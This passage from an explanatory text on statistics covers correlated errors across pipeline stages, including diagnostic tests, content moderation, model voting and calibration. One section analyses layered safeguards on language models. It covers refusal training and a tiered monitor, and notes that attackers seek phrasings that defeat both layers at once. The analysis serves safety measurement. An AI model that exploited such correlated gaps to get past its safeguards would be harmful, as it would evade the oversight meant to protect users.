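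The help page also has an example with three tests for a bacterial infection in dogs. If one positive result is enough to classify a dog as infected, the tests together clear 87.3% of healthy dogs, compared with 74.1% if their errors were independent. Dependence helps here because the false alarms fall on the same dogs. The page also gives a specificity of 100% when all three tests must be positive, but this contradicts its own covariances, which imply that the first and second tests both raise a false alarm on 8.6% of healthy dogs, and the first and third on 7.1%. Since the first test raises a false alarm on only 10.5%, at least 5% of healthy dogs must test positive on all three.

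Errors can be strongly dependent when the second test repeats the first. Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients with symptoms who twice took a test for traces of blood in stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The first test was positive for 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it. If errors were independent, the either-positive rule would be expected to find 99% of cancers and clear 81% of the other patients. But the second test missed the same cancer patient as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, and the rule cleared 86% of the others. The sensitivity estimate is rough because it rests on only ten cancers (the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%). The estimates for false alarms are more precise, and the correlation between false alarms on the two tests was 0.48.

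In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) describe a system for producing systematic reviews of medical research, in which a language model screens every abstract in two separate passes. They call the agreement between the passes test-retest reliability, because the same model, with the same training data, makes both judgements. High agreement means that the model is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong.

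### The 100,000 posts without independence

Retrieval in the example passes on 900 violations and 19,100 harmless posts. Suppose the platform has tested its reviewers on a random sample of these posts, flagged or not, and found that they recognise 90% of violations and wrongly condemn 5% of harmless posts. The classifier flags 720 of the violations, and the reviewers would recognise 810 if they saw them all. Between 630 and 720 violations must therefore be in both groups. The joint sensitivity on retrieved violations is between 0.70 and 0.80, and it is 0.72 if the classifier's and reviewers' errors are independent.

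The range for harmless posts is far wider. The classifier wrongly flags 955 of them, and the reviewers would also wrongly flag 955 if they saw every harmless post. The platform removes only the harmless posts that both get wrong, which could be anywhere from none to all 955.

| How the errors overlap | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Sensitivity of the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
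| Independent | 648 | about 48 | 93% | 64.8% |
| Some posts are hard for both stages | 660 | 254 | 72% | 66.0% |
| As much overlap as possible | 720 | 955 | 43% | 72.0% |
| Misses fall on different violations, false alarms on the same posts | 630 | 955 | 40% | 63.0% |
| Misses fall on the same violations, false alarms on different posts | 720 | 0 | 100% | 72.0% |

Precision can thus fall from 93% to about 40% even though each stage's separately measured error rates stay the same. The extremes are unlikely, but even weak dependence lowers precision quickly. A correlation of 0.1 between the stages' false alarms would raise the number of harmless posts removed from 48 to 138, while the same correlation on the violations would raise correct removals only from 648 to 659. Removals of harmless posts rise proportionally more because two independent 5% errors coincide on just 0.25% of posts, so a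 small covariance is large by comparison. With the correlation of 0.48 from the repeated stool tests, the platform would remove about 482 harmless posts.

The row on hard posts shows how the two stages' errors can be dependent even if neither stage influences the other. Suppose half the violations are blunt and half are coded. The classifier catches 95% of the blunt ones and 65% of the coded ones, and the reviewers recognise 99% and 81%. Suppose also that 10% of harmless posts quote abusive language, as a news report might. The classifier wrongly flags 41% of these and 1% of the rest, and the reviewers wrongly condemn 32% and 2%. On average, the classifier still catches 80% of violations and the reviewers recognise 90%, and each stage is still wrong about 5% of harmless posts. Within each type of post, the errors are independent. But because the same types are hard for both stages, the platform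 removes about five times as many harmless posts as multiplying the two 5% rates would give.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* derives the general result for a hidden trait that divides cases into two groups. That paper (2016) shows that the covariance depends on the product of the two changes in accuracy between the groups. If a share $q$ of the cases has the trait, and it changes the two stages' rates by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the formula is

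$$c=q(1-q)\,\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

For the harmless posts above, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.0108, which accounts for the additional 206 wrong removals. If a platform can identify the trait, it can partly correct its estimate by measuring both stages separately on each type of post, multiplying within each type and adding up the results.

In the paper's simulations, ignoring dependence generally caused little bias, even when the hidden trait had a moderate effect. This is somewhat reassuring when estimating the accuracy of individual tests if the truth is uncertain. It is much less reassuring for a pipeline that relies on two rare errors not coinciding, because a covariance of about 0.01 lowered precision from 93% to 72% here.

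Strong dependence may also lead a platform to overestimate the classifier's precision. In the row with 40% precision, the reviewers confirm 1,585 of the 1,675 posts that the classifier sends them. If the platform treated their decisions as the truth, it would put the classifier's precision at 95%, when it is 43%. Reviewers who see the classifier's decision before making their own may agree with it for that reason alone, which would add to the dependence. The dependence can also differ between groups of users, so equal error rates at each stage don't guarantee equal treatment by the whole pipeline.

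To measure the overlap directly, a platform needs both stages' decisions on the same correctly labelled posts, including some that the classifier did not flag. Two tables of the four combinations of decisions, one for violations and one for harmless posts, are then enough. Without such data, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying values across the range that the separate error rates allow. The problem is harder without trusted labels, because two tests sort cases into four groups, which give only three independent proportions for estimating seven unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities, two specificities and two covariances). Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) state in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* that conventional methods that allow for dependence need results from at least four tests.

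### Ten stages at 95%

A common warning about long pipelines is that ten stages, each 95% accurate, are together right only about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Lin and Yeh give this calculation for their own ten-stage system but argue that it substantially overstates the problem. They assumed the 95% figure because they had no measurements of the system's accuracy.

Dependence between stages can't by itself make the result much worse. If each of ten stages errs on 5% of cases and no two err on the same case, half the cases have an error somewhere. If all ten err on the same cases, only 5% do. The share of cases without any error therefore lies between 50% and 95%, and the 60% expected if errors are independent is close to the bottom of that range.

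One of Lin and Yeh's objections is that people correct errors at five points in the pipeline. If people or later stages repaired half the errors from each stage before those errors did any damage, the figure would rise to 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. If they repaired 80%, it would be 90%. But Lin and Yeh also say nobody yet knows whether the human checks improve or worsen the system's overall accuracy, so the size of this adjustment is a guess.

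They also object that the statistical stages run ordinary software, which does not introduce language-model errors. That is a fair point, though a correct program still gives a wrong answer when it receives wrong data. And they argue that many errors don't compound, because a study wrongly rejected at screening is absent from the later stages. This objection is weaker. The missing study causes no further errors, but later stages can't restore it, and its absence may change the conclusion.

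A more basic difficulty is that the 95% measures something different at each stage. In screening it would be a share of studies, in data extraction a share of numbers, and in the final text perhaps a share of claims. Lin and Yeh cite another system, otto-SR, with a screening sensitivity of 96.7% and an extraction accuracy of 93.1%. If that extraction accuracy holds for the studies that pass screening, multiplying the two rates shows that about 90% of the numbers in relevant studies are both kept and correctly extracted. This doesn't mean that 90% of reviews reach the right conclusion, because losing a small study may hardly change the combined result of a review, whereas one wrong number from a large trial could reverse it.

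Even when the stages' success rates use the same units, multiplying them gives the chance that no stage errs. A pipeline can still reach the right result after an error, as it usually did when Pothuru and colleagues planted search faults. The number of stages matters less than whether later stages have enough information to correct earlier mistakes. The stages in Bu and colleagues' arithmetic pipeline often lacked that information.

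### How much damage an early error does

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of early errors in a pipeline of language-model steps. The pipeline turned human reviews into reference answers for a benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers. It split each review into criticisms and classified them by topic. Where an author disputed a criticism, a model used the meta-review, a summary of the reviews that accompanies the decision on the paper, to decide who was right. Doctoral students then checked the results for 50 papers, and the researchers weighted the error rates by the number of words involved.

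The later decision about the dispute was wrong 31.4% of the time when the classification was right and 47.5% of the time when it was flawed, a difference of 16.04 percentage points. Only 15.7% of the text with a wrong decision came from cases with a flawed classification, because 89% of the text had been classified correctly. The overall error rate was about 33.2%. Even if flawed classification caused the whole difference, perfect classification would only reduce the overall error rate to 31.4%, so improving the later decision could reduce it far more.

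Multiplying the accuracy of each stage understates overall accuracy when some decisions are right despite a flawed classification. In the same figures, classification was right for 89% of the text, and decisions that followed a correct classification were right 68.6% of the time, which multiplies to 61%. The final decisions were right for about 67% of the text, because more than half of those that followed a flawed classification were still right.

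The 16-point penalty probably overstates the harm from bad classification. The model's decisions were entirely right for 48% of the papers, entirely wrong for 18%, and 40% to 60% right for only 12%. Deng and colleagues conclude that some papers are harder. A confusing discussion can cause errors at both steps, which would produce a gap even if the classification had no effect on the decision. As with the coded violations and quoted slurs, a hidden trait of the cases makes the two steps look more closely linked than they are.

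The students' judgements are also uncertain. They agreed with the pipeline's decisions on 80% of the text for accepted papers but only 50% for rejected ones, partly because they tended to side with the reviewer when the meta-review was negative. Disputes between reviewers passed through an additional grouping step, but only two of these cases had an earlier flaw, which is too few to estimate an error rate. To separate the effect of an early error from the difficulty of the case, researchers have to plant errors in randomly chosen cases and compare the results.

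### A vote on shared evidence

Some pipelines ask several models to vote, in the hope that one model's mistake will be outvoted. If each of three reviewers errs independently with probability $p$, a two-of-three majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

For $p$ = 5%, this is 0.7%. But the gain depends on independence, which shared evidence can destroy.

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated this problem for automated reviewers that approve or reject risky changes to computer systems, such as deleting a copy of a database. A two-of-three vote approved 0.7% of 450 unsafe proposals when the evidence was sound, and 96.7% when all three reviewers received evidence from a faulty retrieval step.

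He and Yu report error rates for two reviewers in the faulty condition. Each was wrong about 87% of the time, and both were wrong 76% of the time, as independence predicts (0.87 × 0.87). The shared fault therefore made each reviewer likely to be wrong, but once it had occurred they had no further tendency to agree. When reviewers are wrong more than 50% of the time, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single reviewer, and at 87% the formula gives a failure rate of about 96%. If such faults affected only 1% of unsafe proposals, the vote would wrongly approve about 1.7% of all unsafe proposals, and the faults would cause more than half of those approvals.

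In a broader comparison across several types of fault, three reviewers with the same model label and the same evidence failed 97.3% of the time. With different model labels, they still failed 96.8% of the time. The rate fell to 6.7% when the reviewers had the same label but each used a separate source of evidence, with only one source faulty. Requiring all three to approve lowered the failure rate to 74.4% with shared evidence and to 0.1% with separate sources.

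He and Yu propose counting the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to carry a vote. This number is one for a three-of-five vote in which three reviewers share a data feed. They prove that adding reviewers without raising the number of votes required can never increase this number. In their simulations, a three-of-five vote failed 11.6% of the time when the fault reached two reviewers, and every time when it reached all five.

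The simulation illustrates the arithmetic of shared faults but provides no evidence about real models. The reviewers were random draws with error rates that He and Yu had chosen, and the different models were only labels, so the simulation was bound to find that model diversity hardly helped. Real models might notice that a document looked wrong, some more often than others. He and Yu have published 120 tasks on which researchers could test this, but they report no results from real models. The count of faults covers only those that someone has listed, and it does not measure how likely they are. Reviewers with separate evidence could also still miss the same errors because of their training.

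### Layered safeguards on language models

To protect against misuse, companies that release language models train them to refuse dangerous requests and run a separate monitor to catch harmful answers they give anyway. A harmful answer reaches the user only if both layers fail, so the either-positive rule applies, and the combined miss rate depends on how often both layers fail on the same request.

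OpenAI reported in July 2025 that the training of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, averted bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one test set and 97% on another. The monitor's figure, on a third set, was 84%. These figures don't establish how many dangerous requests would get past both safeguards. Multiplying the failure rates of 12% and 16% gives 1.9%, but the monitor may do much better or worse on the requests that get past the model's training. If both rates came from the same requests, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. Because they came from different sets, even those limits don't apply.

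A monitor can block additional answers but can't release ones the model has refused to give, so the two layers together would stop at least 88% of the inputs in the first set and at least 97% in the second. The number of additional inputs stopped depends on the monitor's recall for the answers that got past the model. Neither figure applies to determined attackers, who look for phrasings that defeat both layers at once and so create the most harmful kind of dependence between the layers' errors.

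A monitor can itself have tiers, such as a fast classifier that scans everything and a slower model that reads only what the classifier passes on. Such a monitor flags content only if both tiers do, so the meaning of a recall of 84% depends on what was measured. If it is the slower model's recall on the content it receives, the whole monitor catches less. With a first-tier recall of 95%, for example, it would catch 80%. If the developer tested the two tiers separately on the same set and found recalls of 95% and 84%, the monitor's recall would be between 79% and 84%. If 84% is the whole monitor's recall, the first tier's recall must be at least that high. A recall figure for each tier is therefore useful only with a statement of which cases it covers. The simplest way to get an end-to-end figure is to run one set of requests through every layer and count the harmful answers that come out.

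Error rates measured on earlier models may not hold for new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as similar to those of earlier models in the series, with new protections against misuse in cybersecurity. But a monitor's recall on harmful answers depends on which harmful answers the model produces. If a new model refuses more of the obviously harmful requests, the remaining harmful answers are probably harder to recognise, and an unchanged monitor will catch a smaller share of them even as the whole system becomes safer.

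## Whether confidence scores stay calibrated across stages

Many classifiers pass a probability to later stages along with a label. An escalation rule compares the probability with a threshold, a formula may combine it with a reviewer's judgement, or the reviewer may see it on screen. All these uses assume that the probability is calibrated, which developers usually check on one test set. But the posts that reach a later stage are not a random sample of that set, so the share of violations among posts with the same probability can be quite different.

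### Selection by the score and selection by anything else

Calibration always depends on how one groups the cases. If Φ(*x*) is the group that case *x* belongs to, Nalisnick and colleagues call a score *f* calibrated for that grouping when

$$f(x)=\Pr(Y=1\mid \Phi(x))$$

so that every case's score equals the share of positives in its group. With a separate group for every distinct case, the score is the best probability that anyone could give from the same information. The usual tests, including expected calibration error (ECE), group cases by the score itself and check whether $\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s)=s$.

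Suppose a stage passes on only some cases, and let *A* be the event that a case passes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passed case with score *s* is positive are

$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s,A)}{\Pr(Y=0\mid S=s,A)}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\Pr(A\mid Y=1,S=s)}{\Pr(A\mid Y=0,S=s)}$$

If the stage selects by the score alone, cases with the same score have the same chance of passing whatever their true label. The last fraction is then 1, so the odds stay at *s*/(1 − *s*) and the score is still calibrated. The formula also implies that, under any other kind of selection, a score strictly between 0 and 1 stays calibrated if and only if positives and negatives with that score are equally likely to pass.

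Selecting cases by anything other than the score can break calibration. Suppose 100 cases have a score of 0.7 and 70 of them are positive, so the score is calibrated. One retrieval route supplied 50 of the cases, including 45 positives, and another supplied the other 50, including 25 positives. The platform then cuts back the less productive route by dropping 40 of its 50 cases at random. About 5 of the remaining 10 are positive, which leaves about 50 positives among 60 cases, or 83%. The score of 0.7 is now too low, even though the classifier is unchanged and the cases were dropped at random within the route.

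The effect can be much larger when retrieval is selective. In the example of 100,000 posts, retrieval keeps 90% of violations and 19.3% of other posts. If the classifier's scores were calibrated on all 100,000 posts, and retrieval were unrelated to the score among posts with the same true label, the odds of a violation at every score would be 4.7 times as high among retrieved posts. A retrieved post scored 0.2 would then be a violation 54% of the time. In practice, a router and a classifier use similar features, so retrieval partly selects by the score and the shift is probably smaller.

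Escalation by threshold preserves calibration because it selects cases using only the score, but escalation on disagreement can break it. Suppose 100 cases are scored 0.9, 90 of them are positive, and the first reader is right about 80% of positives and 80% of negatives. The reader clears 18 of the positives and 8 of the negatives, and these 26 cases go to arbitration because the reader and the machine disagree. Only 69% of them are positive, so an arbiter who assumes a 90% chance for each will trust the machine too much.

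Even selection by score can raise the measured calibration error if the score is only roughly calibrated. Suppose 98,000 of the posts have accurate scores near zero, while the other 2,000 score about 0.5 although only 30% of them are violations. The ECE over all posts is only about 0.004, because the accurately scored posts dilute the error in the other 2,000. If the platform escalates just those 2,000 posts, the ECE in the reviewers' queue is 0.2.

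### Calibration within subgroups

In the example with two retrieval routes, the score was right on average because it was too low for one route and too high for the other. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, measure this kind of error by grouping cases by a variable, such as age, instead of by score. In each group they compare the model's average confidence in its labels with the share of labels that are right:

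$$\text{VECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here each bin *b* covers a range of the variable. With the retrieval route as the variable, the 100 cases have an ECE of zero and a VECE of 0.2.

Kelly and Smyth trained a neural network to detect cardiovascular disease, recalibrated it with a standard method and tested it on 15,000 patients. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.74%, but its variable-based ECE (VECE) by age was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by more than five percentage points for younger patients and overconfident for older ones. A clinic that used it only on older patients would have an overconfident model despite the low ECE. The errors were larger in a network that predicted income from census records. After recalibration, its confidence was off by 9.6 percentage points on average across ages, and by an estimated 23 points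 at the worst age.

In theory the gap can be even wider, since Kelly and Smyth prove that a two-class model can have an ECE of zero and a VECE of 25%. This would happen if every case had a confidence of 0.75, and the model were always right in one half of the population and right half the time in the other. They also prove that ECE and VECE are equal if the model is overconfident at every score and for every value of the variable, or underconfident throughout. Errors stay hidden when overconfidence in some cases cancels out underconfidence in others, and recalibrating on the score alone can create such errors. Before recalibration, the income model's ECE and VECE by age were both 20.67%.

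One fix is to recalibrate separately for different values of the variable. Kelly and Smyth used a decision tree to split the calibration data by that variable alone, kept at least a tenth of the data in each branch, and recalibrated each branch. They found that such methods could reduce both kinds of error.

Multicalibration is a stronger condition that requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where groups may overlap. If $\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s,G=g)=s$ for every group $g$, the short proof above also covers selection that uses both the score and the group. A multicalibrated model would give cases from the two retrieval routes scores of 0.9 and 0.5 instead of 0.7, and cutting the weaker route would leave both scores correct. This protection covers only the chosen groups, so the scores could become miscalibrated again if the platform selected by some other variable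 within a route.

Checking calibration for each group takes a lot of labelled data. Estimating one frequency near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 labelled cases. With ten score bins, each group needs about 3,840. If a group makes up 5% of the posts, a random sample would need about 77,000 labelled posts to contain that many from the group. A platform that can identify posts from the rare group can label extra ones instead.

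Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a more general result for *K* groups that don't overlap, with separate recalibration in each. The number of labelled cases that guarantees success grows in proportion to

$$\frac{K}{\alpha^2\lambda\gamma}\,\log\frac{K}{\lambda\xi}$$

where α is the error one will tolerate, λ the width of the score bins, γ a lower limit on each group's share of cases, and ξ the permitted chance of failure. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the requirement. For the original multicalibration algorithm, which also handles overlapping groups, they quote a bound that grows with $1/\alpha^{5.5}$, so halving the error would multiply it by about 45. These are guarantees for the worst case, and a real dataset may need far fewer labels.

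### Combining a model's score with a person's judgement

Some pipelines combine the model's score and a person's label into a new score. Nalisnick and colleagues examined whether the new score is calibrated when its two sources are. They assume that the model's score is calibrated for some grouping of the cases, $\Phi_f$, and that the person's private beliefs are calibrated for another, $\Phi_h$. The pipeline receives the model's full score but only one label from the person, drawn at random according to those beliefs. A reviewer who thinks a post is 70% likely to be a violation therefore marks it as one 70% of the time.

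They analyse the best possible combined score, $g^*=\Pr(Y\mid \text{person's label},\,f(x))$, and count it as calibrated for a grouping if knowing a case's group would not change the probability of $Y$ once $g^*$ is known. This is weaker than the definition above because it lets the combined score vary within a group.

The combined score passes for the model's groups if the model's output is enough to determine which group a case is in. The reason is simple: $g^*$ already takes the model's output into account, so naming the group adds nothing. It fails for the person's groups if four conditions hold:

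- Two of the person's groups can produce the same label.
- The model gives some cases in both groups the same score.
- The true frequency of violations among those cases differs between the groups.
- The combined score never merges cases to which the model gave different scores.

The proof relies on the fact that a "violation" label doesn't record how clear the case looked to the reviewer. Suppose the model gives 200 posts a score of 0.7. In 100 of them the reviewer recognises a known form of abuse, and 90% are violations. The other 100 look doubtful to the reviewer, and 50% are violations. Under the sampling assumption, the reviewer marks 90 of the clear posts and 50 of the doubtful ones as violations. Of those 140 posts, 106 actually are violations, so the best combined score for all of them is 0.76. That score is correct on average, but it is too low for the clear posts and too high for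 the doubtful ones.

Real reviewers probably don't choose labels at random. Someone who is 70% sure would normally mark the post every time. But the negative result doesn't depend on this detail. If the reviewer marked every post in the clear group and every post they were 70% sure about, both kinds would still have the same label. In a simulation by Nalisnick and colleagues, the combined score had no calibration error within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, the error was 0.090 when the person and the model saw overlapping information and 0.144 when they saw independent information. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting several human judgements per case or multicalibrating the model for the person's groups.

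They also study a method that Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers proposed in 2021, which needs no joint records of the model's and the person's decisions. It estimates the person's error rates from one set of cases, the model's scores from another, and combines them by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(y\mid h,f)=\frac{c_{y,h}\,f_y}{\sum_{y'}c_{y',h}\,f_{y'}}$$

Here $f_y$ is the model's probability for label *y*, and $c_{y,h}$ is the share of cases with true label *y* to which the person gives label *h*. For example, a model gives a post a 0.7 probability of being a violation, and a reviewer then flags it. If the reviewer flags 90% of violations and 5% of harmless posts, the combined probability that the post is a violation is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.015), or 98%.

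The formula assumes that the model's score and the person's label are independent among cases with the same true label. This fails when some posts are hard for both the model and people. Suppose the posts scored 0.7 are all coded abuse or news reports that quote abuse, and reviewers catch 81% of the violations among them but wrongly flag 32% of the harmless posts. The probability that a flagged post is a violation is then 86%, rather than the 98% the formula gives.

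Nalisnick and colleagues prove that Kerrigan's method preserves calibration for the model's groups, under a similar independence assumption about the two groupings. It doesn't preserve calibration for the person's groups because, as before, a table of average error rates doesn't show which posts the person was sure about. They also prove that the method can make a perfect model's scores worse. If the person and the model see the same information, and the model already gives the true probability for every case, the person's label adds no information. The formula still adjusts the score whenever the person does better than guessing, so it counts the same evidence twice.

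To test this on human judgements, the researchers used ImageNet-16H, a set of 28,997 classifications by 145 people who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. Each picture has about six human labels, from which the researchers drew one at random. They estimated human error rates on 70% of the data, tested the combined predictions on the other 30%, and repeated this five times. They varied the calibration of VGG-19, a standard image classifier, with temperature scaling, which makes all the model's probabilities sharper or flatter without changing its preferred label. The best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined predictions, whether judged by accuracy, calibration error or log loss. Temperature can change the accuracy of the combined predictions because it changes how easily the human label overrides the model's.

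The experiment fits the theory, though it doesn't prove that double counting was the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that people had no useful information that the model lacked, reasoning that computer vision has overtaken people on ImageNet. That is less convincing for distorted pictures. A second experiment varied the shared information directly, but it used other models to simulate the human expert working alongside an image model that classified skin lesions. The best-calibrated image model gave the best combination when the simulated expert saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but not when it also saw the image. Tuning a classifier's calibration in isolation may therefore make a combined score worse, and the risk is greatest where the reviewer and the model look at the same evidence.

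### Delegation and the burden on the rule

The alternative is to let either the model or the person decide each case. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that this delegation preserves calibration, because each final prediction comes unaltered from one of two calibrated members. Their argument holds over all the cases each member could have judged, but not necessarily over the cases each one receives. If the assignment rule sends a person 40 of the 50 cases from the weaker retrieval route, the model keeps 60 cases scored 0.7, of which 83% are positive. The model's scores stay calibrated on the cases it keeps only if the rule selects by the score, or by groups within which the score is also calibrated.

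The quality of the decisions now depends on the rule. To make as few errors as possible, it should send a case to the person when

$$\Pr(\text{person is right}\mid x)>\max_y f_y(x)$$

where the right-hand side is the model's confidence in its preferred label. The rule has to estimate the left-hand side. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that this estimate is calibrated for some grouping of the cases, that the rule also sees the model's output, and that exact ties don't occur. They then prove that the rule is optimal if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is.

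The proof is again about averages. Within a group, the rule uses only the person's average accuracy, so it must treat all the cases alike. Suppose the model is 80% confident, and right 80% of the time, on a large set of posts. Reviewers are right about 95% of the time on the half written in a dialect they know and 55% of the time on the rest, or 75% overall. A rule without information about dialect compares 75% with 80% and leaves every post to the model. With that information, a rule can send the posts in the familiar dialect to reviewers and raise accuracy to 87.5%. Both rules use a calibrated estimate of the reviewers' accuracy.

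The more specialised a person's knowledge is, the finer the rule's groups need to be. In the extreme, the rule would have to incorporate nearly all of that knowledge, and the person would hardly be needed. If the person's advantage comes from information that isn't available to the system, such as a doctor's memory of a patient, no rule can identify all the right cases to delegate, and some of the benefit is lost. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore favour combination over delegation when the person has a lot of private information. The drawback of combination is that a person must judge every case.

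### Scores shown to people

In experiments where people see the score and make the final decision, better calibration has not reliably led to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to date paintings, identify cities from photographs, detect sarcasm and guess incomes from census data. Participants gave an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then revise their answer, which they did only about half the time.

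The researchers modelled this behaviour and used the model to find a more persuasive display. If *A* is the log-odds of the original advice, the new display used

$$\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)$$

with α and β chosen to improve people's final answers. This never changes the recommended label, but a positive β sets a minimum confidence. With β = 1, for instance, the advice never appears less than 73% sure. In a randomised test with 50 people per task, the overconfident advice produced more accurate final answers on nearly all four tasks. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities, compared with the original advice.

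These results don't show that overstating confidence is a good general policy. The advice was better than the people on every task (on paintings, it was right 90% of the time, against 64% for people alone), so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The same display could do harm where the person is the better judge. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers. Such averages are often underconfident, so some of the added confidence may have corrected an existing error. The original advice's ECE of 0.074 is consistent with this. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the display can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

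The way a probability is presented matters too. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested displays of a model's uncertainty in a skin cancer screening task. People adjusted their reliance to the model's uncertainty and showed less confirmation bias when the display expressed calibrated uncertainty as a frequency, but calibration alone was not enough. Cao and colleagues credit calibration and format together, although Nalisnick and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the benefit of showing confidence did not depend on calibration.

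The best way to display confidence may also depend on the display's purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised making probability judgements with an AI that was about 94% accurate, then took a test without it. The researchers displayed the same AI's confidence in three ways and concluded that the display best calibrated to the model is not necessarily the best for teaching people. This is relevant to a screening programme that wants its readers to stay competent when the software is down.

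Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez explain that a score can be calibrated on average and still mislead a sensible person who combines it with a first impression. Their explanation doesn't assume that people are bad with numbers. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many of 400 posts are violations.

| | Reviewer leans towards "harmless" | Reviewer leans towards "violation" | All posts |
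|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score 0.4 | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Model's score 0.6 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| All posts | 90 of 200 (45%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and violations are more likely overall among posts the reviewer leans towards calling a "violation". But among those posts, a higher score means a violation is less likely. This could happen if news reports that quote abuse get high scores and also make the reviewer suspicious, while coded abuse makes the reviewer suspicious but gets low scores. The best policy is to remove a post when either the score is high or the reviewer leans towards "violation", but not both, which is right for 75% of posts. A sensible reviewer would instead become more willing to remove a post as either signal rises, and any policy of that kind is right for at most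 70%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist.

Their remedy is alignment, which requires that a violation never become less likely as the score and the person's own confidence rise. They prove that if this holds approximately, some sensible policy is close to optimal. Multicalibration for each level of the person's confidence is enough to achieve alignment. In the table, the model would report 0.1 and 0.8 for posts in the left column, and 0.7 and 0.4 for those in the right. The model needs the reviewer's first impression as an input, so the pipeline has to record that impression before the model gives a score. Once the score takes the impression into account, the most accurate policy is to follow the score, and the reviewer's second look helps only if it brings in new information.

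To see whether misalignment matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 answers from 471 people on the same four tasks. People raised or lowered their confidence in line with the score, whatever their first impression. Their answers ranked cases better with the advice than without it on all four tasks, but better than the model alone only on identifying cities, the task where the scores were closest to alignment. On paintings, the AUROC was 0.73 for people alone, 0.82 for people with advice and 0.87 for the model. This suggests that misalignment matters, but the four tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody in the study saw aligned and unaligned scores for the same task. The researchers ask readers to treat the conclusion with caution.

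### Why calibrated scores are not enough for a safe rule

A platform might hope to avoid these difficulties by obtaining calibrated probabilities from both the model and the reviewer and combining them with a fixed rule. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that no such rule is safe in general. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst of the members whose scores it combines, which is a very low bar. They prove that every reliable rule must always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain. (A score of exactly 0.5 is a harmless special case.)

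A small example shows how this can happen. The rule here follows whichever of the two is more confident.

| Posts | Truth | Model's score | Reviewer's score | Rule's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Violation | 0.6 | 0.2 | Wrong |
| 2 | Harmless | 0.6 | 0 | Right |
| 12 | Harmless | 0 | 0.2 | Right |
| 3 | Violation | 0.2 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| 2 | Harmless | 0 | 0.6 | Right |
| 12 | Harmless | 0.2 | 0 | Right |

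Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated. For example, three of the five posts that the model scores at 0.6 are violations. The model and the reviewer each classify 29 of the 34 posts correctly, but the rule classifies only 28 correctly. Averaging the two scores and removing posts above 0.5 gives the same 28.

Peng and colleagues prove the general result by constructing examples of this kind. A rule that doesn't always follow the model overrules it at some pair of scores. They construct one set of cases in which that decision is wrong and the rule does worse than the model and no better than the reviewer. In another set, the rule does worse than the reviewer and no better than the model. When the two sets are combined, the rule does worse than both the model and the reviewer.

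The exception for certainty suggests that one member can normally decide, with the other overriding only mistakes it is certain of. A score of 0.95 is not enough, because among cases where the two disagree, the true frequency may be far from 95%. The arbitration example, where a score of 0.9 corresponded to a true frequency of 69%, is a mild case.

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't predict that ordinary combinations will fail. It covers only fixed rules for yes-or-no decisions, judged by the share they get right. If probabilities are scored by squared error instead, the average of several members' probabilities is never worse than the worst member. The theorem also assumes that nobody knows how the members' scores jointly relate to the truth. A platform can learn this if it keeps both scores and later establishes the correct labels. In the table's example, the platform would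 find that every post with one score of 0.6 and the other of 0.2 was a violation, and a rule based on both scores would classify all 34 posts correctly. Separate calibration tests of the model and the reviewer, however large, could not reveal that pattern.

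## Measuring the rule that sends cases to people

An escalation rule splits incoming cases between the machine and the reviewers. Reviewers can only correct the errors that the rule sends them, so two models with the same accuracy can leave very different numbers of errors uncorrected. The rule therefore needs its own metrics in addition to the model's accuracy.

### Which errors reach a person

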